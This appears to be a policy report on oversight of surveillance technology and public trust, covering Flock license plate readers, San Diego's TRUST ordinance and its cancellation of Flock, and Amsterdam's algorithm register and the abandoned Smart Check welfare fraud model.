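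Some evidence suggests that internal audits work. That same week, the police department in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees, including four officers, after the audit function, which was voluntary at the time, helped it discover that they had searched for friends and family and let an outside officer use the system. But the agency that employs the officers also reviews their searches. In Grand Traverse County, Michigan, for instance, a detective captain in the sheriff's office does the audits, according to Interlochen Public Radio (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union called the shorter storage period a possible "step in the right direction" and dismissed the rest as "retreads". Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice argued that judges issuing warrants, rather than police officers, should decide whom to search for and when.

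Police value the cameras highly, and some of the strongest support comes from departments that had reason to be angry with Flock. Mountain View's police apologized for the access in a statement that also credited the cameras with helping to investigate burglaries and a reported kidnapping. Pflugerville's police chief said the readers had helped protect the city during critical incidents. Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) reports Flock's claim that its system aided about a million investigations nationwide in a year and helped find about 10,000 missing people. These figures don't show how many cases police would have solved anyway, and the University of Washington researchers cite studies with conflicting findings on how much plate readers help.

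Canceling also has drawbacks. After Austin dropped its contract, Mayor Kirk Watson said in May 2026 that the readers could have helped police catch three suspects in a citywide shooting spree more quickly, according to Axios' *Behind Austin's Flock blowback* (2026). Austin's police say they may still ask neighboring forces for help that involves Flock data, so residents of a city that cancels can still be recorded in the network when they drive out of town.

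### Whether the distrust was warranted

The anti-surveillance group Secure Justice counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock between 2021 and the end of August 2026, 90 of them in that last month, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). Cancellations are a rough measure of trust. Texas agencies unplugged at least 900 cameras after the state cut funding, and some may have done so because they lacked money, not because they distrusted Flock (Runnels, *At least 900 Flock cameras have been unplugged in Texas*, 2026). Campaigners also count departures but not renewals, and Flock said in February that it was gaining customers faster than it was losing them.

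Mountain View's and Pflugerville's distrust of Flock was warranted in Jacovi and Miller's sense. Both cities had relied on Flock to admit only the agencies they approved, and their councils withdrew because the logs showed that it had not. Officials in both cities also limited their distrust to Flock. Mountain View began looking at other vendors, and Pflugerville's council is still considering tools for its police. Denver switched from Flock to Axon's plate readers in February 2026, with new rules on storage and sharing. These cities were reacting to broken limits, unlike respondents in the 2018 survey experiment, who lost trust after a mere mention of plate readers.

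It is harder to assess whether residents were right to distrust the police departments. Most departments were misled along with everyone else, and Mountain View's department published a finding that embarrassed it. Yet departments had assured residents that the police controlled their own data, without reading the logs that would have shown otherwise. Residents had good reason to think the departments were careless, but less reason to think they were dishonest.

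Tempe, Arizona, canceled its Flock contract in August 2026 although officials had seen no misconduct there. This could still be reasonable, because all Flock customers depend on the same company and software. A sharing failure in one city is therefore evidence about the others, and Pflugerville's settings had looked correct too. Elsewhere, wider events mattered as much as evidence about the cameras. O'Hara, in Santa Cruz, says the killing of Renee Macklin Good by an ICE agent in Minneapolis on January 7, 2026, convinced her that her city should leave the network. The council voted to do so six days later.

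Disclosing new limits did not always keep residents' support. In late 2025, police in Flagstaff, Arizona, removed the city's data from state and national searches, shared it with only two local agencies, and cut storage from 30 days to 14. Residents still opposed the cameras, and the council ended the contract. Mayor Becky Daggett had hoped the limits would work but concluded that the community had lost trust in Flock. The residents could not have known about the failures in Mountain View and Pflugerville, which came out later and showed that correct settings did not guarantee that limits would hold. San Diego, which had a privacy board and annual reports, also canceled its contract.

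The company's response to its critics did not help. In late 2025, Langley wrote to customers that Flock and the police were under "coordinated attack" from activists who wanted to "normalize lawlessness". Jim Williams, the police chief in Staunton, Virginia, replied that the local critics were citizens asking questions, and called their efforts "democracy in action". The city published the exchange when it announced it was ending its contract.

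Some cities weighed the same concerns and kept their cameras, according to Michigan Public. In its *FLOCK Camera FAQs*, the Kalamazoo Department of Public Safety in Michigan promises to share data only with approved agencies in southwest Michigan, and not with ICE or any nationwide search. But keeping the cameras doesn't show that residents trust the police with them, and the promise depends on the same kind of settings that failed in Pflugerville. Council votes and public comments mostly reflect the people who care enough to turn up. A May 2027 referendum on Flock cameras in Laredo, Texas, should provide a better measure.

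## San Diego: a privacy board, annual reports and a canceled contract

San Diego's license plate readers came with safeguards that campaigners elsewhere were still asking for. The police had to publish rules for the cameras and report on their use every year, a volunteer board reviewed those documents, and the elected council could withdraw its permission at each annual review. The council did so on November 16, 2026, three years after approving the cameras.

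### Streetlights with cameras inside

In 2016 San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors that would tell residents about traffic and parking. The fullest history is *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by the Partnership for the Advancement of New Americans (PANA), an immigrant rights group that campaigned against the streetlights' cameras. The Sustainability Department had proposed the lights, and the police took more than a year to realize that about 3,000 of them contained cameras. From 2018 detectives used the footage to solve crimes, including a fatal shooting at a chicken restaurant. The footage also helped convict a sheriff's deputy who had shot a fleeing man.

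Residents found out about the streetlight cameras later than the police did. In January 2020, a council committee unanimously rejected a draft policy on the streetlight data. Officers also used the streetlights 35 times to gather evidence against demonstrators during that year's protests over George Floyd's murder, according to *Majority of City Council Approves Police Surveillance Tools* (2023) on OB Rag, a local news blog. In September 2020, Mayor Kevin Faulconer ordered the cameras off until the city had an ordinance to govern them, according to Cities Today, a trade publication.

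Up to this point, events in San Diego resemble those in Baltimore in 2016, except that Baltimore's City Council had no power to write rules for the police. In August 2022, San Diego's council unanimously adopted the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) ordinance. Gizmodo's *San Diego Citizens Wrest Control of Surveillance Tech* credits the ordinance to a long campaign by local organizers.

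### How the ordinance works

The ordinance applies to every city department, though most of the argument has been about the police. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026) sets out the process for a new technology:

1. **Use policy:** The department writes rules on who may use the data, for what purposes, how long the city keeps it and who else can get it. It must hold at least one public meeting in each council district where it plans to use the technology.
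2. **Impact report:** The department describes the technology's cost, its likely effect on civil liberties, other cities' experience with it, and the alternatives it considered.
3. **Board review:** The Privacy Advisory Board can recommend the technology, recommend it with changes to the policy, object, or make no recommendation. If the board does nothing for 90 days, the department can go to the council without its advice.
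4. **Council vote:** To approve the technology, the council must find that the benefits outweigh the costs, that civil rights will be safe, and that no effective alternative would cost less and intrude less. Its approval makes the use policy legally enforceable.
5. **Annual report:** The department reports how it used the technology, who outside the city received data, what settings changed, what residents complained about and whether anyone broke the policy. The board comments, and the council decides whether the use may continue.

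This gives outsiders much more than a transparency portal does, because they learn about a system before the city buys it and can compare its later use with written rules. It also lets the council stop a system. The board cannot do so, and it depends for its information on the department under review, which writes all three documents.

The board's guide offers advice on audits to make up for this. It recommends using an auditor independent of the staff being checked and testing whether the vendor's settings match what the department agreed to. That test would have caught the statewide search setting in Mountain View, but not the failure in Pflugerville, where the settings looked correct. The guide came out in March 2026, more than two years after a similar failure in San Diego.

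### The board's advice in 2023

The ordinance faced its first real test in 2023, when the police proposed 500 new streetlight cameras combined with plate readers. On June 22, all six board members present voted to reject the impact report and use policy, according to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2023). In the draft memo they adopted, the board's *San Diego Police Department Proposal to Acquire Smart Streetlights*, members accepted that the police were short-staffed and needed to solve crimes, but objected that the department had not supplied critical information the ordinance required.

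*It's Time for City Hall to Hit Reset on Surveillance Oversight* (Hofer, 2023) describes board members at that meeting as visibly frustrated by the department's refusal to answer questions. Members of the public accused the police of bad faith. Brian Hofer had advised San Diego on its oversight framework and chaired a similar body in Oakland, so he was hardly neutral, but the board's memo supports his account of the missing information.

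The council did not follow the advice. Its Public Safety Committee backed the proposal 3–1 in July, with Raul Campillo and Marni von Wilpert in the majority, according to OB Rag's *Battle Brewing Between San Diego Privacy Advocates vs Supporters* (2023). The full council approved the cameras on August 1. The board sent the council another unanimous memo in November, this time about the contract, and the council approved the contract on November 14. The San Diego Police Department's *San Diego Police Get Final Approval to Deploy Smart Streetlight* (2023) announced that the cameras were the first technology authorized under the ordinance. The city signed a five-year agreement with Ubicquia, which supplied the streetlight cameras, and Flock supplied the plate readers.

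The board had mainly complained that nobody could properly weigh crime against privacy without the missing information. An elected council is entitled to weigh them differently from an appointed board, but by approving the proposal without that information, the council showed departments that an incomplete disclosure could be enough.

### How the city loosened its own rules

The council also reduced what the ordinance covered. The original law gave the city one year to get approval for technology it already owned. In August 2023 the council extended that to four years, so police could keep using older systems without a vote until September 2026. The vote was unanimous, according to StateScoop's *Surveillance tech reporting rule pushed back 3 years in San Diego*.

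In early 2024, the council passed a larger set of amendments, voting six to two for changes the mayor had proposed. The majority argued that the law wasted time on uncontroversial technology such as key-card access to city buildings (Axios, 2024). The complaint was fair, since a volunteer board that has to review every card reader has less time for plate readers. But the exemptions went well beyond card readers. The City of San Diego's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024) also excludes technology the city uses to investigate its own employees, software that police use to analyze data from approved systems, and the work of city staff assigned to federal task forces.

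By July 2024 the board had too few members for a quorum and could not meet. KPBS's *San Diego's surveillance watchdog hobbled as mayor leaves vacancies unfilled* (2024), a report by the local public broadcaster, quotes privacy advocates who blamed Mayor Todd Gloria. One former member accused his administration of deliberately delaying appointments to stifle oversight. Whatever the reason, the vacancies helped anyone who wanted less scrutiny, because the board could not object without meeting and the department could go ahead without it after 90 days.

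### What the annual review did with bad news

The first serious failure came within weeks of the contract. Outside agencies searched San Diego's plate data nearly 13,000 times without authorization between December 29, 2023, and January 17, 2024, according to Tamrat, a reporter for the newspaper Voice & Viewpoint. That is about 650 searches a day. Most of the searches were probably routine, like the outside searches in Pflugerville's logs.

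Accounts differ on who had access. In a statement quoted by KPBS (2025), Gloria blamed a configuration error for letting agencies within California search the data and said the city did not share it with federal immigration agencies. The Dispute Index's *San Diego plate reader internal affairs searches and shutoff vote* (2026), a summary of the controversy, lists Border Patrol and Immigration and Customs Enforcement among the agencies that searched it. Both statements could be literally true if federal agencies gained access without the city choosing to share the data, but a resident who heard only the mayor's statement would have been badly misled.

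The council knew about the unauthorized searches when it held its annual review on December 9, 2025. Police Chief Scott Wahl told members that the department had expanded its audits and tightened its rules on sharing. Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025) reports the department's figures of about 600 investigations, more than 400 arrests and $6 million in recovered property. As with Flock's national figures, nobody knows how many of those cases police would have solved without the cameras. After nearly six hours of testimony and debate, the council voted five to three to keep all 54 of the department's surveillance technologies, including the plate readers.

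The system arguably worked, because the council heard about a failure and what the police had done about it, then made a decision. But the police were the main source of evidence that they had fixed the problem. Voting on 54 technologies at once did not help either, since a member who doubted one had to consider the rest at the same time.

That same month, the department signed a one-year contract for another Flock product, a data platform called Nova, without taking it through the review. Nobody on the board knew until Axios obtained the contract through a public records request. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the police said Nova was exempt, that they had never used it and that they no longer planned to. The exemption may have applied, because the 2024 amendments exclude software for analyzing data from approved technology. In Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech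 oversight* (2026), the board's chair, Tim Blood, asked for a formal role in deciding what needs review. Until then, the department could in effect decide whether the board would hear about a purchase.

### What changed council members' minds

In June 2026 a majority of the council again voted to continue the Flock contract. That month, Marx and Hargrove (2026), in *A Flock license plate reader linked a San Diego man*, reported that a man had spent a month in jail because police misread a plate reader hit and tied him to a crime that happened while he was five miles away. In September the local American Civil Liberties Union foundation sued the city and its police over the readers.

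Stephen Whitburn, who had voted for the readers several times, changed sides on October 13. He said that the cameras frightened people at a time when federal agents were detaining immigrants and some citizens, and that many residents worried the cameras were part of the crackdown. He did not cite any new finding about the San Diego police. McWhinney (2026) reported in *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority* that Whitburn's switch gave the council a majority against Flock. Eight days later, a committee voted unanimously to advance the cancellation.

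On November 12, McWhinney (2026) reported in *San Diego Police Used Flock to Surveil Officers, Domestic Violence Victim* how the police had used the readers the year before. According to the records, internal affairs was investigating an officer in August 2025 for allegedly starting a sexual relationship with a woman he had met on a domestic violence call, and investigators had the plate data searched for his personal car and for hers. Some news stories have since described this as an officer misusing the cameras to track a victim, which is not what the records show.

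The search did not show the two cars near each other. Location data from the officer's patrol car later placed it at the woman's home. The ordinance exempts such vehicle locators, which is reasonable because they track city property. Getting the data that helped the investigation therefore did not require looking up where a crime victim had been driving.

Police said that their policy allowed such searches and that internal affairs had used the readers in six misconduct investigations, each involving specific allegations. Others thought the searches clearly breached the city's policy. The officers' union, the San Diego Police Officers Association, demanded that the department stop using Flock in noncriminal investigations of its members. Even if the police were right about the policy, few residents would have guessed that "solving crimes" included internal misconduct investigations.

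Campillo and von Wilpert withdrew their support after the report. Campillo said his support had always depended on the system's operators keeping the trust placed in them, and that the searches called "the entire program into question", according to *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a KPBS article reposted by PANA. This comes close to Jacovi and Miller's definition of warranted trust, because he had named the conduct he relied on and changed his mind when he learned the operators had fallen short of it.

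A majority against Flock already existed in October, before anyone on the council cited the internal affairs searches, so the searches explain only the size of the program's defeat. In October Gloria was still saying that limits on the readers would make "life easier for criminals", and he could have vetoed a narrow vote. Campillo and von Wilpert gave the opponents enough votes to override him, and the day after the story broke Gloria announced that he would not use his veto.

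### Where the information came from

The decisive facts about the internal affairs searches, the Nova contract and the wrongful arrest came from reporters rather than from the reports the ordinance required. The unauthorized outside searches are a partial exception, because the department found those itself.

The annual report was badly suited to revealing the internal affairs searches. It has to list violations of the use policy, but the police did not think they had violated it. It must also describe how the department used the technology, and could have mentioned misconduct investigations there. But in November 2026 Campillo spoke of *learning* about searches that were then 15 months old. The reports are also slow to reach the council, which considered the 2024 figures in December 2025. On the same schedule, it would have considered a search from August 2025 in December 2026.

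The ordinance did give opponents a way to act on the news. Because the council had to renew its permission every year, they did not need to wait for the five-year contract to expire or persuade the mayor to cancel it. Council President Joe LaCava moved the review up from December to November 16. In cities without such a law, residents with the same evidence have to find another way to bring the question to elected officials.

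Nearly everyone who spoke at the meeting opposed the contract, according to *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026), an NBC 7 article reposted by PANA. The council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to end authorization for the plate readers, and separately voted 5–2 to end the streetlight cameras. It kept dozens of other police surveillance technologies, so its distrust was fairly specific to those two.

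The mayor acted on the vote, and by noon the next day every officer had lost access except two administrators who were winding the system down. The cameras were still on their poles that day, according to KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026). On November 20 Flock confirmed that it had disconnected its service. Ubicquia will remove the cameras at no cost to the city, which plans to delete any data not already saved as evidence.

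When Gloria announced that he would accept the council's decision, he said that San Diego had some of the strongest privacy safeguards in the country, but that "safeguards alone are not enough" and Flock had clearly lost public trust. Nobody measured that loss with a survey, and the police still had supporters. The immigration crackdown and the failures in other cities had also turned opinion against Flock nationally. The case therefore cannot show that oversight lowers trust, but it clearly shows that oversight can fail to preserve it.

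### Oakland's older commission

Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission, which Hofer helped form in 2016, is several years older than San Diego's board and was a model for people designing such bodies elsewhere. It also reviews police technology and advises an elected council. In December 2025 the council approved a new Flock contract although the commission had voted against it.

The councils in both San Diego and Oakland overruled their privacy experts on plate readers. Oakland's commission had more experience and a longer record of scrutiny, but it still had no veto, and the argument over Flock remained unsettled. Hofer went on to found Secure Justice, the group that counts cities' cancellations. An advisory body is much better at informing its members and the campaigners who follow its meetings than at stopping a purchase.

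### Does it help to be heard and then ignored?

San Diego asked for advice and rejected it, so it matters whether consulting people makes them more likely to accept a decision that goes against their advice. There is good experimental evidence that being heard matters for its own sake. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) gave students a work target and varied whether and when they could comment on it. Students who commented before the researchers set the target thought the process fairest. Those who commented only afterward, when they could no longer change the target, still thought the process fairer than students who could not comment at all.

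That result would encourage an operator that wanted to hold hearings and ignore them. But the students were judging a minor task, and nobody had formally advised the researchers to do the opposite.

*Process vs. Outcome?*, by Werner and Marien, tested whether people who don't get their way in a political decision accept it more readily when citizens took part than when politicians decided alone. Earlier studies had often concluded that people care mostly about getting what they want and much less about the process. Werner and Marien argued that a government choosing how to decide should instead compare losers' reactions under different processes, since any process produces losers. In their survey experiments, participation made decisions seem more legitimate to losers too, though people who got their way were still more satisfied.

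In these cases the losers lost to other citizens, but in San Diego the consulted body agreed with the privacy advocates and the council overruled it. Van Dijk and Lefevere (2023) tested a situation much closer to San Diego's in *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?*, an online experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium. Respondents read about a decision that politicians made either alone or after consulting a minipublic, a group of ordinary citizens, usually chosen by lot, who study an issue and make recommendations. Compared with when politicians decided alone, political support was higher when the government adopted the group's recommendations and lower when it did not.

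A government that cared only about support would therefore have to estimate how often it would follow a panel's advice. Suppose, as an invented example, that following the advice raises support by 4 points and ignoring it lowers support by 6. Consultation would then raise support on average only if the government followed the advice more than 60% of the time. Officials thus have an incentive to protect their popularity by consulting only when they expect to like the advice, or by choosing a panel that will give the advice they want.

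The Belgian result also suggests that people judge a consultation partly by what the government does with it. This is more reassuring than the finding about the students, because it means an operator can lose support by holding a hearing and ignoring what people say. That loss may not always be deserved, since a council can have good reasons to reject advice. The experiment did not test whether people would forgive a refusal that came with a convincing explanation.

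San Diego differs from the experiment in other ways. Its board consists of appointed community members and specialists rather than citizens chosen by lot, and many residents had probably never heard of its advice. Three years, with much other news, also passed between the rejected advice and the canceled contract. The campaigners of the TRUST SD Coalition, which had formed during the fight over the first streetlights, did follow the board. Respondents in Belgium read and answered questions about one decision, while the coalition returned to the council at every annual review.

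## Amsterdam: a public algorithm register and a welfare fraud model tested in the open

Like San Diego, Amsterdam went ahead with a sensitive system against the advice of a body it had consulted. The system, Smart Check, was a computer model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, and the advisory body represented people on welfare. But Amsterdam tried the model on real applications, found that it did not work as intended, and dropped it within months. The city had also listed Smart Check in a public register and given its code to reporters, who learned far more from the code than anyone could from the register.

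### What a register entry contains

An algorithm register is a public database of the software that a government uses to make decisions or help its staff make them. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registers in September 2020, according to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026). The City of Amsterdam (2021) described its register as a set of quick overviews with more detail for those who want it, and invited residents to send feedback. In December 2022 the Dutch government opened a national register, which now includes Amsterdam's entries.

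Each national entry has sections on general information, responsible use and how the algorithm works, plus metadata. Smart Check's entry in the Algorithm Register, titled *Researchworthiness*, includes the model's purpose, the city's arguments for it, the data it used, staff's role in the final decision, and a list of risk assessments. It leaves out the code and any figure for how often the model was wrong.

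The organization that uses an algorithm writes its register entry, and Peljto and colleagues point out that nobody independent has to verify it. Registration is voluntary, and each city decides whether an algorithm is risky enough to list. *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (Bagchi, 2025), a study of data protection in the ten largest Dutch cities, found that nearly all of them use algorithms for parking checks but only some list them.

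Amsterdam could not have listed all its algorithms. In 2023 its audit office concluded that the city lacked a good overview of them and had properly examined only one for fairness, according to Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico algoritmes*. The city accepted the office's recommendations and promised to fill the register and make it better known.

### How complete the registers are, and who reads them

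The national register grew from 109 algorithms at its launch to 1,450 in June 2026, but nobody knows how many it should contain. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit inventoried AI systems at 70 government organizations for *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* and found only 5% of them in the register. The government replied that some systems don't have to be registered, such as those that affect citizens only indirectly. That could explain some of the gap, but at the time officials were also still working through the systems that did belong in the register.

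Bagchi counted 66 entries for Amsterdam, 18 for Rotterdam and none for Breda or Nijmegen. Rotterdam's own audit office had identified at least 60 advanced and possibly risky algorithms there, and Breda had used data dragnets to look for fraud in poor neighborhoods, knowing it had no legal basis. The number of entries is also a poor guide to how open a city is. Nijmegen, with no entries, was the only one of the ten cities to answer a records request within the legal four weeks, according to *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in city counsels* (2025), a summary by Bits of Freedom, the digital rights group that published Bagchi's study.

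For *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) interviewed 27 people who run the Dutch registers or would be expected to use them, such as regulators and campaign groups. Public bodies disclosed selectively, and the watchdogs did not find the registers useful. But filling in an entry made civil servants ask whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed its risks. The register may therefore improve conduct a little even if residents never look at it.

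Few Amsterdam residents know about the algorithm register. In May 2023 the city's research department sent a survey to 200 randomly chosen members of its panel, and 99 completed it. *Citizen participation in the use of algorithms by the municipality of Amsterdam*, published on openresearch.amsterdam, reports that 94% of respondents had never heard of the register, even though they were interested enough to finish a survey about algorithms. When told about it, 39% said they would use it. Far more, 90%, wanted to be able to contest a decision made with an algorithm. One respondent explained that the register would be useful only to someone who already knew that an algorithm had played a part in their case.

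The national register drew about 400 visitors a week in its first months, in a country of some 18 million people. The government's study of the register's users, ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), included ordinary citizens in only four of its 43 interviews. Most interviewees found the site clear and reliable, although some doubted that it was complete because many fields were empty.

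Nobody has measured whether the register changes trust in the city. It has so few readers that it could hardly have a visible effect on average trust. If it raised trust by 0.3 standard deviations among the 6% of respondents who had heard of it, average trust among all respondents would rise by about 0.02 standard deviations.

### The design of Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a fraud model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that investigators would look at fewer people and find problems more often. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer residents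 facing debt collection.

The fullest account of what followed is a joint investigation by the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, which the Pulitzer Center republished as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical findings.

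The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that calculates a score mostly by adding a separate contribution from each characteristic, so that staff can see what raised the score. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to leave out stand-ins for them, such as postal codes. Any application that scored above 0.56 went on to investigation.

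The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had picked those people, so it could learn their prejudices as well as their skill. More than half of the training cases were labeled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A model trained on such a sample is likely to flag too many people.

### The Participation Council's objections

City staff presented the plan in the fall of 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of welfare recipients and their advocates. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said they had wanted to know whether the model would help or harm them. After hearing the council's comments, the city cut the number of characteristics the model used, dropping some that could introduce bias, including age.

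The members were still not persuaded after two more meetings. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. It called the use of an algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The members then stopped taking part.

The city argues in its register entry that a model better than staff at picking cases would mean fewer needless checks and so be more proportionate. It could add that it was looking for incorrect applications, which include honest mistakes and are more common than fraud. But these replies hold only if the model works, and they do not answer the council's objection to experimenting on people's rights. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported it, because there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits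 system.

In the Pulitzer Center account, everyone else asked for approval had given it, including the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected because he thought the city had used every tool that responsible AI experts recommend on an idea that was bad to begin with. The elected city council heard about the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to start, and did not get a vote.

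### Four ways to measure fairness

The city wanted the model to treat groups equally, but equal treatment can be defined in several ways. The table gives Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity: share of all applicants whom the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share: share of all applicants whom it wrongly flags | 13.7% | 17.7% |
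| False positive rate: share of those with nothing to investigate whom it wrongly flags | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate: share of those it flags who have nothing to investigate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model appears unfair to Dutch applicants when judged by its false discovery rate, but unfair to everyone else when judged by the other measures. The city chose to equalize the false positive share because it reasoned that needless investigations do harm and that each group should bear the same burden of them.

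That choice is defensible, but it still leaves some people worse off. The figures in the table imply that about 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants were labeled as warranting investigation. If the city met its goal exactly and the model wrongly flagged 14 of every 100 people in each group, those 14 would come from 53 Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, but from only 40 non-Dutch ones. An honest Dutch applicant would then face a 26% risk of a needless investigation, and an honest non-Dutch applicant a 35% risk. No model that wrongly flags people can equalize both measures when the underlying rates differ.

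The underlying rates are in doubt because the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers judged migrants more harshly in the past, some people were wrongly counted as worth investigating.

### Correcting the bias

In May 2022 the city tested the model on about a year of recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. It wrongly flagged non-Dutch people 30% more often than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which governments rarely do before introducing such a system, and found the opposite bias.

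To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those from non-Western applicants and more to those from Western ones. Among applications that were in order, they did the reverse. This weakened the link in the training data between deserving investigation and the characteristics common among non-Western applicants.

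In tests, the correction worked for nationality, the only bias the developers had tried to correct. But the gap between parents and people without children grew. The city had not checked for that gap, and the reporters found it later. The corrected model also seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests, so the city went ahead with a live pilot in 2023.

| Who or what screened the applications | Wrongly flagged more often, by nationality | Wrongly flagged more often, by sex |
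|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, in tests | Neither | Men |
| Corrected model, in the live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

### The live pilot and the decision to stop

The pilot ran for about three months, and the model scored nearly 1,600 applications. It sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, although the aim was to send fewer, and it was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Its biases had also reversed, and it now made the same kinds of mistakes as the caseworkers.

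Some of these problems looked fixable. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, and the city could have raised it. The reversal is harder to explain, and chance may account for part of it. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, that would be 80 men and 98 women, and a gap of that size arises by chance about one time in seven. With higher error rates, the same 22% relative gap would be stronger evidence of bias. The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain, because Lighthouse Reports found that the model fully replaced their screening during the pilot, while the Pulitzer Center account describes a human reviewing the same applications.

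De Koning and others wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, though he accepted that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council he was stopping the pilot. He later said other parties would rightly have criticized him for continuing with a biased algorithm. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

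The national childcare benefits scandal was still fresh. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits, and the public learned of it only in 2019. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. The algorithm was only part of the cause. In *Fair decision making in justice with AI*, the Dutch research institute TNO also blames officials' blind adherence to strict rules. But the parents could not see how the government had singled them out, and no outsider could test the system for bias. Amsterdam, by contrast, found the faults in Smart Check after three months and 1,600 applications.

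### What openness achieved

The city's own tests ended Smart Check. The reporters published their findings only in June 2025, a year and a half after Groot Wassink's announcement. Openness probably still helped, because the officials running the pilot knew outsiders would see the results. Lighthouse Reports had requested the code and documents in January 2023, and the city had complied at once, although similar requests elsewhere had taken the reporters more than a year. Groot Wassink's explanation also suggests he was thinking about having to defend the figures in the council chamber. In Rotterdam, officials told Lighthouse Reports that they had never tested their own welfare model for bias, so they had no such figures to defend.

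Opening the model to reporters also let people outside the city judge it on evidence. Privacy law kept the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters designed tests, and the city ran them and returned only totals for each group. The reporters used these totals to confirm the city's account of the bias and found the problem with parents that the city had missed. Lighthouse Reports concedes that the method required trusting the city's numbers, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. But the reporters saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures, which largely matched the city's internal reports.

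The register contributed almost nothing to this. Amsterdam submitted Smart Check's entry in spring 2023, after the reporters had asked for the code. The entry was last changed in September 2025 and now marks the model as out of use, but it still describes the pilot as about to finish. According to the entry, the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and assesses applications better than staff do. The live pilot contradicted both claims. Residents who read only the register will therefore think better of Smart Check than the city does. The entry is misleading because nobody updated its account of the pilot, a problem it shares with Baltimore's outdated promise to delete pictures after 45 days.

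An outside check might catch such errors. In a letter to parliament (*Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025), the state secretary responsible for the national register declined for now to make registration a legal duty, but said the government's audit service would test the entries for quality and completeness.

### What the city and its critics concluded

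No survey measured Amsterdammers' trust in the city before and after Smart Check. Some respondents to the 2023 survey said the childcare benefits scandal had lowered their confidence in algorithms and in government, but the city ran that survey before the pilot ended and did not repeat it.

An operator that publishes its own failure gives better evidence of trustworthiness than one that publishes a policy, because a careless operator would have more to hide. Residents who followed the case therefore had some reason to trust the city's testing more, but they also had reason to distrust its decision to begin the project. Van der Vliet said that her group had "distrusted it from the start", partly because the computer might discriminate. The group had no evidence about this model at that point, but its distrust drew on long experience of how the city treats people on welfare, and the pilot bore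 it out.

The city's executive has continued to defend the use of algorithms in general. In its 2023 reply to the audit office, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam), it called a ban undesirable and unnecessary, and argued that a well-designed algorithm can be less biased than a caseworker. The audit office had urged the executive to make decisions about high-risk algorithms itself, and the executive promised that these algorithms would come to it for approval. However, the policy adviser Harry Bodaar told reporters that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

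Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, worried that the many protocols had hidden political questions, such as whether the city should profile people at all. Van der Vliet and other advocates would have preferred the city to deal with the rising cost of living and the paperwork that recipients face. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, objected that by stopping, the city went back to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in welfare decisions, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

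## Public oversight of AI developers: published frameworks, incident reports and outside assessors

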